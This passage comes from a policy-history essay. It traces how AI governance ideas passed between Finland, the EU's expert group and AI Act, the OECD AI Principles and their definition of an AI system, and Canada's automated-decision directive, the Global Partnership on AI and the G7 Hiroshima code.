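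The expert group's later policy recommendations also weaken the charge of ethics washing. Published in June 2019, they returned to the language of red lines, as Daly and colleagues point out. They called for a ban on AI-based scoring of citizens and limits on mass surveillance, as Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) reported. If the industry members had hoped that a debate on ethics would keep bans off the agenda, it did so for less than three months. However, Fanny Hidvegi, a member from the digital rights organisation Access Now, still found the recommendations too vague about safeguards and enforcement.

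### From the guidelines to the AI Act

The European Commission has said that the concept of trustworthiness and the seven requirements guided its later legislation. It lists the February 2020 White Paper on AI among the policies that drew on the group's work. But in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, two ethicists from the group complained that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts when it wrote the White Paper.

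The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the final text of 2024 refers to the guidelines. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, lists them among the documents the Act's rules are meant to take into account. One recital, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the law, repeats all seven of the guidelines' requirements and describes them as non-binding principles.

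Several of them also became binding duties for high-risk systems:

- Human agency and oversight became a duty to design systems so that people can supervise them and stop them.
- Technical robustness and safety became a duty to reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- Transparency became duties to keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and to give users clear instructions.
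- Data governance became rules on the quality of training data, including checks for bias, which also cover part of the requirement on fairness. Privacy stayed mostly with the EU's data protection law.
- Accountability runs through the duties on risk management and quality management.

Societal and environmental well-being fared worst. The Act mostly leaves it to voluntary codes of conduct.

The guidelines therefore shaped much of what a provider of a high-risk system must attend to, but little of how the law works. Under the regime Ferrario describes, a provider must show that a system meets the requirements before putting it on the market, monitor it afterwards, and have it reassessed after a substantial modification. The EU had long regulated machinery and medical devices in a similar way, and the Commission adapted that model to AI.

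Most of Metzinger's red lines also reappeared in the Act, some in a weaker form. The ban on social scoring and the transparency duties for chatbots cover two of them. The Act also bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats. Autonomous weapons are missing because the Act does not apply to military systems. The long-term risks returned in part. After the release of ChatGPT, the Parliament and the Council added the separate duties for general-purpose AI models, and a recital mentions the problem of keeping the most capable ones under control and in line with human intentions.

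When one of its people chairs an expert group, a government hopes the group's work will lead to binding law, as it did here. But only what was in the guidelines reached the Act this way. If the guidelines' principles came mostly from the European Group on Ethics, AI4People and the Commission itself, then so did the parts of the Act based on those principles.

### Influence in the other direction

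There is also evidence that the EU shaped Finnish policy. In *Discursive framing and organizational venues*, af Malmborg and Trondal (2023) examined how far the Commission had managed to coordinate AI policy in the Nordic countries. They analysed policy documents found through a systematic web search and interviewed people involved in making the policies. They concluded that central elements of the EU's way of talking about AI had entered Nordic public documents, to a degree that varied with each country's administrative capacity.

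According to Polcumpally's (2023) summary, *Discursive framing and organizational venues* covered Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Iceland. The researchers used software to code the documents and interviews by theme, and found that many Nordic initiatives had started outside government and that private companies had largely shaped Finland's policy.

Frans af Malmborg's 2025 doctoral thesis covers political documents and debates from 2016 to 2022. According to the University of Agder's *There's a kind of overconfidence that AI will solve most things*, he found that Nordic politicians often talk as if they had their own AI policy, though most of it is copied from the EU's and adapted to local conditions. He also found that the market and industry largely shape the EU's direction.

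These findings need care in the Finnish case. The first Finnish report appeared in October 2017, and af Malmborg and Trondal date the Commission's first policy document on AI to 2018, so the report cannot be a copy of it. They also set out to measure the EU's influence on its members, so a phrase that a Finnish official first suggested in Brussels would look like EU influence if it later appeared in a Finnish document. This could have happened, because Finland was active in the group of member states that worked on the EU's coordinated plan for AI in 2018.

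For ethics, however, downloading fits the dates better. The Finnish programme had no key action on ethics in 2017 and took up the subject in earnest in 2018, as the EU did. Its final report calls the expert group's draft "an excellent basis for national application". A government that had written the draft's main ideas would be unlikely to describe it as something to apply at home. Most likely, the two texts resemble each other because both drew on the same international debate and Finland then adopted the EU's version.

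Finland gained early knowledge of where the EU was heading and a good reputation in AI ethics from the arrangement, which probably helped its experts get other posts. Meeri Haataja, who chaired the programme's ethics sub-group, later chaired a programme for certifying the ethics of AI systems at the standards body of the IEEE, a worldwide association of engineers. Finland also took part in the OECD's work on AI.

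### Applying the AI Act in Finland

Börzel expects states that upload their own policies to the EU level to adapt to EU rules more easily. If Finland's early start had worked this way, the country should have found the AI Act easier to apply than countries that started later.

There is little sign that Finland's early start on AI policy helped it meet the first deadline under the EU's AI Act. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would supervise the Act and to set fines. Finland's law on supervision took effect on 1 January 2026, five months late. Many other members took even longer. Denmark's law was in force on the day of the deadline, although the Finnish ministry's 2019 comparison of national strategies had listed Denmark among the countries that had only included some AI measures in a broader digital strategy.

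This is not very surprising, because the Finnish programme had built networks, courses and voluntary principles, while the Act requires inspectors, legal powers and penalties. Finland gave most of the supervision to authorities that already monitored products and services, with Traficom, the transport and communications agency, as the central contact point. That probably kept costs down, but a country without an early AI programme could have done the same.

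Finnish companies may have gained more. All those that answered a survey a few months after the ethics challenge said they had begun to write their own principles. A company that has already thought about who is responsible for its AI systems has a head start on the Act's paperwork, though probably a modest one, since the technical file for a high-risk system requires far more than a page of principles. There seem to be no published figures comparing compliance costs in Finland with those elsewhere. Preparation should save the most on the duties for high-risk systems, but these were not due to apply until August 2026, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them. That proposal is in keeping with Finland's later support for lighter rules.

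## The OECD AI Principles

While Ala-Pietilä's group was writing the EU guidelines, an expert group of about the same size was preparing a text for the OECD, and Finland had an official in that group too. The group's work led to the OECD AI Principles of May 2019, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Their definition of an AI system later went into the AI Act. Most of the versions in between are public, so readers can trace individual words from an expert paper into a binding law.

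### From expert paper to Recommendation

In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, which consists of government delegates, agreed to set up an informal group of experts to scope out principles for AI. The group was called AIGO, a name the OECD has also used since 2022 for a working party of government delegates. According to the background note in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology hosted one meeting and the United Arab Emirates another. The group's last meeting was at the World Governments Summit, an annual gathering in Dubai, according to the summit's *AIGO expert group meeting in partnership with OECD*.

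The experts produced a final paper, which the committee used to draft the Recommendation. The committee consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft at a special session on 14 and 15 March 2019, at most six weeks after the experts' last meeting. This left governments little time to rethink the experts' concepts. Ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May. All 36 OECD members at the time agreed to it, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to Public Finance Focus' *AI ‘must put people first’* (2019).

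The text has five principles for everyone who develops or uses AI:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The document then makes five recommendations to governments, on research funding, the digital ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. The principles overlap heavily with the EU guidelines, published six weeks earlier, but the overlap is weak evidence of who copied whom. Both groups worked through the same winter and used a common vocabulary, and the EU group had published its draft in December.

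### Who sat in the group

The OECD's participant list names 55 members. Countries sent 31 of them, and the European Commission sent two officials. Nine represented business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community, including people from IBM and Microsoft. The OECD invited the remaining 13 as individual experts, among them employees of OpenAI, DeepMind, MIT and Harvard.

Small states were well represented. Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and Singapore each had one national official in the group. Finland's was Antti Eskola, from the ministry that ran the national AI programme. Singapore, which does not belong to the OECD, sent a manager from its Infocomm Media Development Authority. It could therefore be present when the experts settled the concepts, although it would have had no vote later on. South Korea and the United States had the largest delegations,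 with three people each.

None of the six officials from these small states had a leading role, however. Wonki Min, the Korean vice-minister, chaired both the group and the committee that received its paper. Two subgroups did the conceptual work, one on what AI is and the other on the life cycle of an AI system, from design to retirement. The moderators of the first were Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, and Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator. The moderators of the second were Jim Kurose, of the US National Science Foundation and the White House science office, and Nozha Boujemaa, who also chaired the working group on the EU guidelines.

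Of the countries with these roles, only Slovenia, with about two million people, is clearly small. South Korea, with some 52 million, is much larger, as are Canada and the UK. Slovenia also had little AI policy of its own to promote internationally, since it adopted its national AI programme only in 2021. Grobelnik's knowledge of AI explains his place in the group better than any Slovenian policy does.

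### What the chair did with the position

Min's two posts gave him unusual control, because he first steered the experts towards a paper and then steered the governments that negotiated over it. If an expert who also works for a government can bring national policy into an international text, Min had about the best opportunity to do so.

The chair seems to have made only modest use of his position. In June 2025, a government representative at the OECD told Natorski in an interview that the chair had guided the debates towards a framework the United States could accept. This is one anonymous recollection from six years after the event, but it is easy to believe. The OECD decides by consensus, so any chair who wanted a result had to find out early what the Americans would refuse.

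The final text is consistent with this account. It is voluntary, its preamble calls for a policy environment that "preserves economic incentives to innovate", and AI developers need only give people information that is "appropriate to the context". But Korea, Japan and several European members also had technology industries to protect and may have wanted the same wording. The United States also did not have to rely on the chair's goodwill, because it had three people in the group, one of whom moderated a subgroup.

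By this account, Min acted much like the Dutch chemicals expert in Brussels, and it is hard to show that he brought anything from his own country into the text.

### Where the definition came from

The experts' clearest contribution was two definitions at the start of the Recommendation. These came from their paper, which the OECD describes as a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its life cycle.

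The scope of any AI law depends on how it defines AI, as Trincado Castán (2024) points out in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*. A firm that uses ordinary statistical software may have to meet the same duties as one that trains neural networks if the definition is broad, while a narrow definition can exempt a product because its makers used an older technique.

The countries decided at the outset to define an "AI system" rather than "AI", because a system is more tangible and easier to make policy about, according to the OECD's *What is AI?* (2024). Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that most of their definitions go back to the OECD's work. AIGO in turn took its basic idea from a textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by the computer scientists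 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the textbook, an intelligent agent perceives its surroundings and acts on them. AIGO described an AI system in almost the same way. Sensors take in data, an "operational logic" turns the data into an output, and actuators use the output to change something in the environment.

A credit-scoring program, for example, receives data about an applicant and produces a score, but it cannot approve or refuse a loan. Strictly speaking, it has no actuator, so it would not be an AI system on its own. AIGO's diagram allowed people to serve as sensors and actuators, so the bank employee who acts on the score completes the system. Sun and colleagues think this stretches the term further than most people would expect.

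### How the wording changed

AIGO's definition ran to two long sentences. The Recommendation kept the first idea and dropped the account of how a system perceives its environment, builds a model of it and interprets the model. The wording then changed several times on its way into EU law:

| Text | What an AI system is | Objectives | Outputs | What the outputs influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGO's paper | "machine-based system" | "a given set" | recommendations, predictions, decisions | "the Environment" |
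| OECD Recommendation, May 2019 | "machine-based system" | "human-defined" | the same three | "real or virtual" environments |
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | "software" made with listed techniques | "human-defined" | "content" added | environments the system interacts with |
| European Parliament draft, March 2023 | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit" | no "content" | "physical or virtual" environments |
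| OECD revision, November 2023 | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit" | "content" included | "physical or virtual" environments |
| AI Act, 2024 | "machine-based system" | "explicit or implicit" | "content" included | "physical or virtual" environments |

The words "human-defined" appear in the Recommendation but not in AIGO's definition. There seems to be no public record of which government, if any, asked for them. The 2023 revision removed them, and the OECD explained in a post that objectives can also be implicit. A self-driving car may follow programmed traffic rules without any explicit aim of protecting lives, and a chatbot like ChatGPT acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback on its answers. AIGO's vaguer "given set of Objectives" would have covered both cases.

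The OECD added "content" to its definition of an AI system to make clear that it covers systems that generate text or images. It replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are real too, and because the new word matched other international texts. It also added that systems differ in how much they adapt after deployment. A voice recognition system, for example, may adjust to its user.

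These explanations give the purpose of each change but not its origin. Most of the new words were already in EU drafts. A Council of Europe background paper quotes the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which listed "content" among an AI system's outputs two and a half years before the OECD did. Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition* quotes the European Parliament's draft of March 2023, which included "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments" eight months before the OECD's revision.

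The revised definition also says that a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. In the EU, the member states introduced that verb. Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in late 2021, circulated a compromise text in which an AI system receives data and inputs from machines or humans and infers how to achieve its objectives. The governments kept the verb in their joint position of December 2022. The phrase about inputs from machines or humans closely follows AIGO's paper, which came partly from a subgroup with a Slovenian moderator. The similarity is suggestive, and it is the closest this case comes to a small state carrying an idea from one text to another. But the paper had been public for two years, so the wording alone cannot show that Grobelnik or his government brought it to Brussels.

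### Why the EU and the OECD converged

The EU adopted the OECD's definition in the final step, but some of its wording had already appeared in EU drafts. The usual summary, which the OECD (2024) gives in a report to its own Council, describes only that final step. Sun and colleagues are closer when they describe a two-way feedback loop, but they credit the OECD's revision with five phrases that the AI Act adopted. Two of these, "machine-based system" and "varying levels of autonomy", were already in the 2019 Recommendation, and the other three had appeared in some form in the drafts of the Parliament or the Council. The OECD did contribute the words on adaptiveness, which none of those EU drafts had, and a single sentence that combined the pieces.

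The OECD and the EU both wanted their definitions of AI to match. The OECD said that the revision was a chance to align its definition with rules being prepared in the EU and Japan, and that this would reinforce its central position in AI governance. A definition that the EU ignored would have lost much of its value as an international reference. EU lawmakers needed wording that companies outside Europe would recognise, and the Parliament and the Council had started from different texts. According to *OECD's Revised AI Definition*, a news summary, the EU's negotiators stopped discussing the definition until the OECD had settled its own. The news site DailyAI reports that the OECD's committee and its working party on AI adjusted the new definition to align it with the AI Act. Neither source is strong, but both accounts fit the dates.

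The text was also not foreign to the EU, since 22 of its 27 members belonged to the OECD in 2023 and the Commission takes part in the OECD's work. Contact had become routine as well. The OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024) recounts that in July 2019 the committee agreed to create a standing network of experts because it thought AIGO had worked well. One member of the network, according to the OECD's page *Juha Heikkilä*, is a Commission adviser who previously led a unit that helped develop the EU's 2018 AI strategy and worked with the High-Level Expert Group. With people like him involved in both places, it is hardly possible to tell whether a phrase was first suggested at the OECD or in the EU.

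Even so, the two definitions are not identical. The AI Act covers systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", the OECD's wording from 2019. The OECD had just removed that wording because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changes over time.

The agreement has not settled what the definition's words mean. In *What are AI systems?*, Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) trace the EU definition from the Commission's list of techniques to the final text, which describes what a system does instead of how its makers built it. They argue that the central test, whether a system infers how to generate outputs, is still vague when applied to real products. The OECD uses "infer" for both building a model from data and using it later, which is broader than the word's ordinary technical meaning. This matters less for the OECD, because its principles are voluntary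 and it states that its definition deliberately leaves liability aside. In the AI Act, the same words determine whether a company has legal duties.

The result for small states is mixed. The AI Act kept "machine-based system" and the trio of predictions, recommendations and decisions from the AIGO experts' paper, but dropped the Commission's own starting point, software made with listed techniques. An expert group with no legal power had more effect on this part of the law than the institution that proposed it. Yet the concept came from an American textbook that most participants would have known, and different moderators would probably have arrived at something similar. Large members also determined how far the text could go. The 2019 version had to be acceptable to the United States, and in 2023 the OECD adjusted it to a law that the EU was about to pass. A small state inside the EU had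 some say in that law, but Singapore and Switzerland did not.

### The G20 and the 2024 revision

The principles spread quickly beyond the OECD. In June 2019, a month after their adoption, the leaders of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes China, India and Russia, met in Osaka and welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the Recommendation. Japan held the presidency, and two Japanese professors had sat in AIGO. The timing mattered because Japan could offer a finished text that the other rich democracies had already approved. Finland, Denmark and Singapore have no seat of their own in the G20, so ideas they had discussed in AIGO reached China through other governments.

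The effect on national policy is harder to judge. The OECD's 2024 report counted 41 national AI strategies among the countries that had signed up to the Recommendation, compared with only a few anywhere in 2017, and found that most of them shared the Recommendation's themes. This is weak evidence of influence, since strategies written before 2019, such as Finland's, had many of the same themes. Explicit use is better evidence, and the report says that the UK and Israel reflected the principles in their own cross-sector principles, that Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye built on them in their strategies and governance frameworks, and that the Council of Europe used the revised definition in its AI convention. Singapore was not among the six non-members that joined in 2019, but it had signed up by December 2023.

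Ministers revised the rest of the Recommendation in May 2024. They added passages on misinformation, environmental sustainability and the misuse of AI systems. They also strengthened the safety principle by adding that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that threatens to cause undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The OECD had first sent government delegates a questionnaire about what needed to change. The questions on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI models came from an earlier questionnaire sent only to G7 members.

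## Canada, the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI

As a G7 member, Canada took part in those earlier talks on advanced AI, but it had already been trying to shape international AI policy for years. In March 2017 it announced the world's first national AI strategy, with C$125 million for research centred on Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. It then tried to promote abroad a rule for automated decisions in government and an international body of AI experts, which got much further than the rule despite having less content.

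### How the Canadian rule works

The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees how Canada's federal government is run, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive took effect in April 2019 and gave federal departments a year to comply. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 federal institutions when they automate all or part of an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. These include decisions on permits, benefits and entry to Canada.

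The Directive also covers programs that only score or summarise a case for an official. The technology matters little, so simple if-then rules are covered if they replace human judgment, while a spam filter is not, even if it runs on AI. The Directive does not apply to private companies or provincial governments.

Before a system goes into use, the department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Nearly two thirds of that maximum comes from questions about impact on people and the environment (up to 52 points) and about data (up to 55). The rest covers the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. Officials must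 say, for example, whether they could reverse the effects of a decision and how long those effects would last.

The tool converts the score into a percentage of the maximum and uses it to assign one of four levels. The mitigation questions have their own score of up to 77 points, for measures such as consulting outside groups, checking data for bias, keeping an audit trail and letting people appeal. The tool takes 15 per cent off the raw impact score only if a department earns at least 80 per cent of those points.

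Suppose a department wants to automate decisions on a housing benefit, and its answers add up to 90 points. That is 53 per cent of 169, which puts the system at Level III. With 61 mitigation points, or 79 per cent, the system stays at Level III. With 62, the department passes the threshold, the score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and the system drops to Level II. With the same mitigation, a riskier system with 110 points would fall from 65 to 55 per cent and remain at Level III. Good mitigation therefore lowers the level only for systems near the bottom of their band.

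The level matters because the duties rise with it. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has these main requirements:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
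| Explanation | General, published | Individual, for refusals and regulatory action | Individual, for refusals and regulatory action | Individual, for refusals and regulatory action |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | A person | A person |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with a check on completion |
| Approval | None | None | The department's top official | Treasury Board |

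In the housing example, one extra mitigation point would remove the requirement that a person make the final decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed requiring a public notice for every system and a senior official's approval even at the lower levels, I and II.

Departments also assess themselves. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that tools from Dubai and a university in Ghana also rely on self-assessment. An official who doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, which can make a system look safer than it is. A system that helps prioritise employment insurance work received a raw score of 30, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. That put the system at Level I under an older version of the tool, and it needed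 no outside review or public notice.

### Did the EU copy the Canadian levels?

Like Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the EU's AI Act sets duties by level of risk. The Directive came two years before the Commission proposed the Act, so Canada passes the test of acting first. The case for a match between the two texts is much weaker, and German influence better explains most of their similarity.

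Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert panel appointed by the federal government, published its opinion in October 2019. It proposed a five-level "criticality pyramid", ranging from systems that need no special rules to systems that the law should ban wholly or in part. Fortune (2019) reported that the commission called for EU-wide rules based on its recommendations.

| | Canada's Directive | German proposal | EU proposal of 2021 |
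|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Federal departments | Public and private bodies | Companies that sell AI systems, and some users |
| Levels | Four | Five | Four |
| How a system gets its level | Points from a questionnaire | Likelihood and severity of harm | Mainly lists of uses in the law |
| Lowest level | Published assessment and explanation | No special rules | No new duties |
| Highest level | Allowed with Treasury Board approval | Full or partial ban | Ban |

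The EU proposal resembles the German one at both ends of the scale, whereas Canada bans nothing and requires paperwork even at its lowest level. The Canadian Directive's most distinctive feature, its method of adding up points, is not in the EU text.

German ideas also reached Brussels by a documented route. In its White Paper of February 2020, the European Commission cited the German panel's five-level system, a Danish data ethics seal and a Maltese certification scheme to warn that separate national rules could split the EU market. The White Paper itself divided AI only into high-risk uses and everything else. That summer, the German government called this too crude and asked for a finer classification. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had four levels, with a ban at the top.

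This sequence makes German influence likely but doesn't prove it. The EU already sorted medical devices into risk classes, and in June 2019 Ala-Pietilä's expert group had called for a risk-based approach and some bans. Germany is also the EU's largest member, so even a clear German success would be weak evidence of what small states can do.

The best evidence for Canada's influence is that people close to the Commission knew about the Directive. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) described it for the Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, alongside frameworks from six other countries, including Germany and Singapore. But they finished the manuscript in the month the Commission published its proposal. Their summary also wrongly dates the Directive to 2018 and gives it six levels instead of four, so it is hard to believe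 that anyone was using the Canadian levels as a template.

One duty in the AI Act looks more Canadian. Public bodies, and some private ones, must assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Parliament pressed for this duty during the negotiations. Here too, the duty has likelier sources than Canada, because EU data protection law already required impact assessments and the Dutch government had published its own tool for assessing algorithms and human rights in 2021. The general idea also came from outside Canada. The AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, proposed algorithmic impact assessments for public agencies in April 2018, a year before the Directive took effect.

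The OECD has helped to publicise the Canadian tool by listing it in a catalogue, under the entry *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The listing shows that the OECD considered the tool useful, but not that any OECD text drew on it. The OECD AI Principles have no levels or scores. There is firmer evidence that the OECD influenced the Canadian tool. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), two questions about the type of model refer officials to the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems.

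The only evidence that the EU or the OECD borrowed from Canada is that their approaches broadly resemble Canada's. Canada may have had more influence on other national governments, which can adopt a public tool under an open licence without negotiating with anyone. This openness also makes borrowing hard to trace.

### From an international panel to the Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI began with Canada's G7 presidency in 2018. That June, just before the G7 leaders met in Charlevoix, Quebec, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Emmanuel Macron of France announced plans for an international study group on AI. The leaders then endorsed a short "common vision" for AI, with commitments on research, skills, public trust and human-centred technology. In December, at a G7 conference in Montreal, Canada and France presented a mandate for an International Panel on AI.

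Canada and France modelled their proposed panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists assess the state of climate research and governments approve the summaries line by line. Such a panel could influence rules without writing them, by giving governments a common account of the risks so that negotiators would argue less about facts. This was a sensible proposal for Canada, which had many prominent AI researchers but a modest market.

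The United States was the only G7 member that refused to join. American officials worried that the panel would duplicate the OECD's work and lead to heavy-handed regulation. France hosted the G7 in 2019 and continued the plan, by then called the Global Partnership on AI, but could not persuade the United States to join. The Americans agreed only in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, presented the partnership as a way for democracies to work together against China's misuse of AI.

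The partnership started in June 2020 with 14 countries and the EU, including small states such as Singapore, Slovenia and New Zealand. Its secretariat was at the OECD in Paris, which partly answered the American complaint about duplication, and centres in Montreal and Paris supported the experts. The new name reflected a change of purpose, from assessing what scientists knew, as the original panel was supposed to do, to running practical projects on subjects the members had agreed on.

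Without Canada's G7 presidency and its alliance with France, the Global Partnership on AI would almost certainly not have existed, at least in the form it took. But Canada needed a larger partner from the start, and it took two years and a change in American foreign policy for the whole G7 to join.

### What the partnership produced

The experts worked in four groups, which covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist, co-chaired the group on responsible AI in its early years. The groups produced reports on using AI to fight climate change, on trusts that manage data on people's behalf, on workers' experience of AI, and on how social media platforms recommend content. The partnership grew to 29 members by 2023.

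Most of this work was advice that no government had to answer, but one proposal came closer to law. In 2023, experts from the social media project argued that companies should release a powerful generative model only together with a reliable tool for detecting its output. The AI Act now requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way so that others can detect them. The two ideas are related, and some of the experts had contacts with European lawmakers. But watermarks were widely discussed that year, and seven large American companies had promised the White House in July that they would develop them. The Act also left out the specific part of the proposal, which was to make release conditional on a detection tool.

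The partnership stopped being a separate body for several reasons, none of which seems decisive on its own. Its experts wrote for ministers who met about once a year and had no text to negotiate, whereas the OECD experts of 2018 and 2019 wrote for a committee that was about to draft a Recommendation. Canada and France paid for much of the expert support, so the work depended heavily on two governments' budgets. The OECD had also built its own network of AI experts, backed by many of the same countries and based at the same headquarters. By 2023 the partnership largely duplicated the OECD's work, as the United States had warned in 2019.

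ChatGPT then brought AI to the attention of heads of government. They wanted quick agreements on the most capable models and turned to the G7 and a new series of summits. The partnership had been created for almost exactly this sort of problem, but its projects ran on an annual cycle, and its members included countries that had taken little part in the debate about advanced AI.

In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, the partnership and the OECD announced that they would combine their work on AI. The new arrangement kept the name Global Partnership on AI and brought together 44 countries, with OECD members and non-members on an equal footing. Countries such as India, Serbia and Singapore gained a regular place in OECD discussions of AI without joining the OECD. The body Canada had founded became part of an organisation in which Canada is one of many members.

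The idea of a scientific panel survived after the partnership lost its independence. Britain commissioned an international report on AI safety in 2023 and chose Bengio to chair it, and the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Both are closer to the 2018 plan than the partnership ever was. But neither can clearly be credited to Canada, because climate science already offered an obvious model.

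### The Hiroshima Process and Canada's voluntary code

The G7 began its response to ChatGPT under Japan's presidency. At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the leaders told ministers to discuss generative AI, and the OECD surveyed members on the technology's risks and benefits. On 30 October, the leaders published 11 guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems.

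Under the code, developers should take 11 kinds of action. They should test for risks before and after release, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and publish policies for managing risk. They should also protect their models against theft, help users recognise AI-generated content, and fund research on safety. The code is voluntary, and for more than a year nobody outside the companies had a systematic way to see who was following it.

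Italy, which held the G7 presidency in 2024, asked the OECD to develop a reporting system. The OECD tested it with companies that summer and opened it in February 2025. Companies answer a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as identifying risks, security and content labelling, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations had taken part by April, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Readers can compare what companies say they do, but the OECD doesn't verify the answers, and a company that files nothing faces no penalty. As with the Global Partnership on AI, the G7 began the work and the OECD took it over.

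Canada published a voluntary code on 27 September 2023, about a month before the G7 published its code. The government meant it as a stopgap until Parliament passed a law on AI. Its six headings are accountability, safety, fairness and equity, transparency, human oversight and monitoring, and validity and robustness. The first signatories included the Canadian firms Cohere, which develops large language models, and Telus, a telecommunications company. Tobi Lütke, the head of the online commerce company Shopify, refused to sign, arguing that Canada needed builders more than referees.

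Ideas could have moved in either direction between the Canadian code and the G7's, because Canada was drafting its own code while it negotiated with the G7. The Canadian code was published first, but the Hiroshima Process had started four months earlier, and on 7 September the G7's digital ministers, including Canada's, had already agreed to prepare principles and a code and had outlined their likely contents. This timeline makes it less likely that the Canadian code fed into the G7's.

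The wording of the Hiroshima code suggests another source, the eight voluntary commitments that seven American companies made to the White House in July 2023. These covered testing by internal and external teams, sharing information on risks, protecting unreleased models, outside reporting of weaknesses, watermarks, public reports, research on social risks, and the use of AI to address society's greatest challenges. The Hiroshima code covers nearly all of them, including the last, which isn't an obvious subject for a code about safety. It has no separate heading for fairness or human oversight, which are prominent in the Canadian code. The Canadian code also divides duties between the developers of a system and the organisations that manage its operation, while the Hiroshima code addresses developers.

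The features that set the Canadian code apart are largely missing from the G7's Hiroshima code, and the features the two codes share were already in the American commitments. Canada probably contributed to the Hiroshima code during the negotiations, as every member did, but its national code looks more like a parallel effort than a source.

### The Canadian law that followed the EU

Canada drew on ideas from abroad when it tried to regulate private companies. In June 2022, fourteen months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, a larger bill on privacy. Companies responsible for "high-impact" systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased results, monitor whether their measures worked, and publish a description of each system. The maximum fine for organisations would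 have been C$25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue, whichever was higher. The maximum for companies in the EU proposal was €30 million or 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The bill was much vaguer than the EU proposal. It left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, and critics complained that Parliament was being asked to approve a law without knowing what it covered. In autumn 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that brought it closer to the European text. They listed seven areas of high-impact use, including hiring, health care, biometric identification and policing, and most of the seven also appear on the EU's list of high-risk uses. They also added duties for general-purpose AI systems, a few months after the European Parliament had voted for similar ones, and moved the definition of AI closer to the OECD's. The government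 presented the amendments as a way to keep Canadian rules compatible with those of its partners.

The bill left out the Directive's four levels. It set a single high-impact category for companies, much like the EU's high-risk one, instead of extending the scoring system that Canada's own departments had used for three years. This was reasonable, since a questionnaire for civil servants doesn't easily become a legal test for companies that might face large fines. But if the Directive was not the model for Canada's own bill, it is even less likely to have been the model for the EU's law.

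The bill died without a final vote in January 2025, when Trudeau announced that he would resign and Parliament was prorogued, which ends all unfinished government bills. In June 2025, Evan Solomon, the first minister for AI in Mark Carney's government, said that Canada would put less emphasis on regulating AI and more on its economic benefits. The government's privacy bill, introduced in June 2026, does not include AI regulation. Canada was among the first countries to write AI rules for its own government departments, but it still has no general AI law for companies.

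### The G7 presidency of 2025

Canada had another chance to set the agenda when it hosted the G7 leaders in Kananaskis, Alberta, in June 2025. It had opened an AI safety institute the previous November, and a Canadian was chairing the international report on AI safety. Canada could have used either to make a proposal about the most capable AI models.

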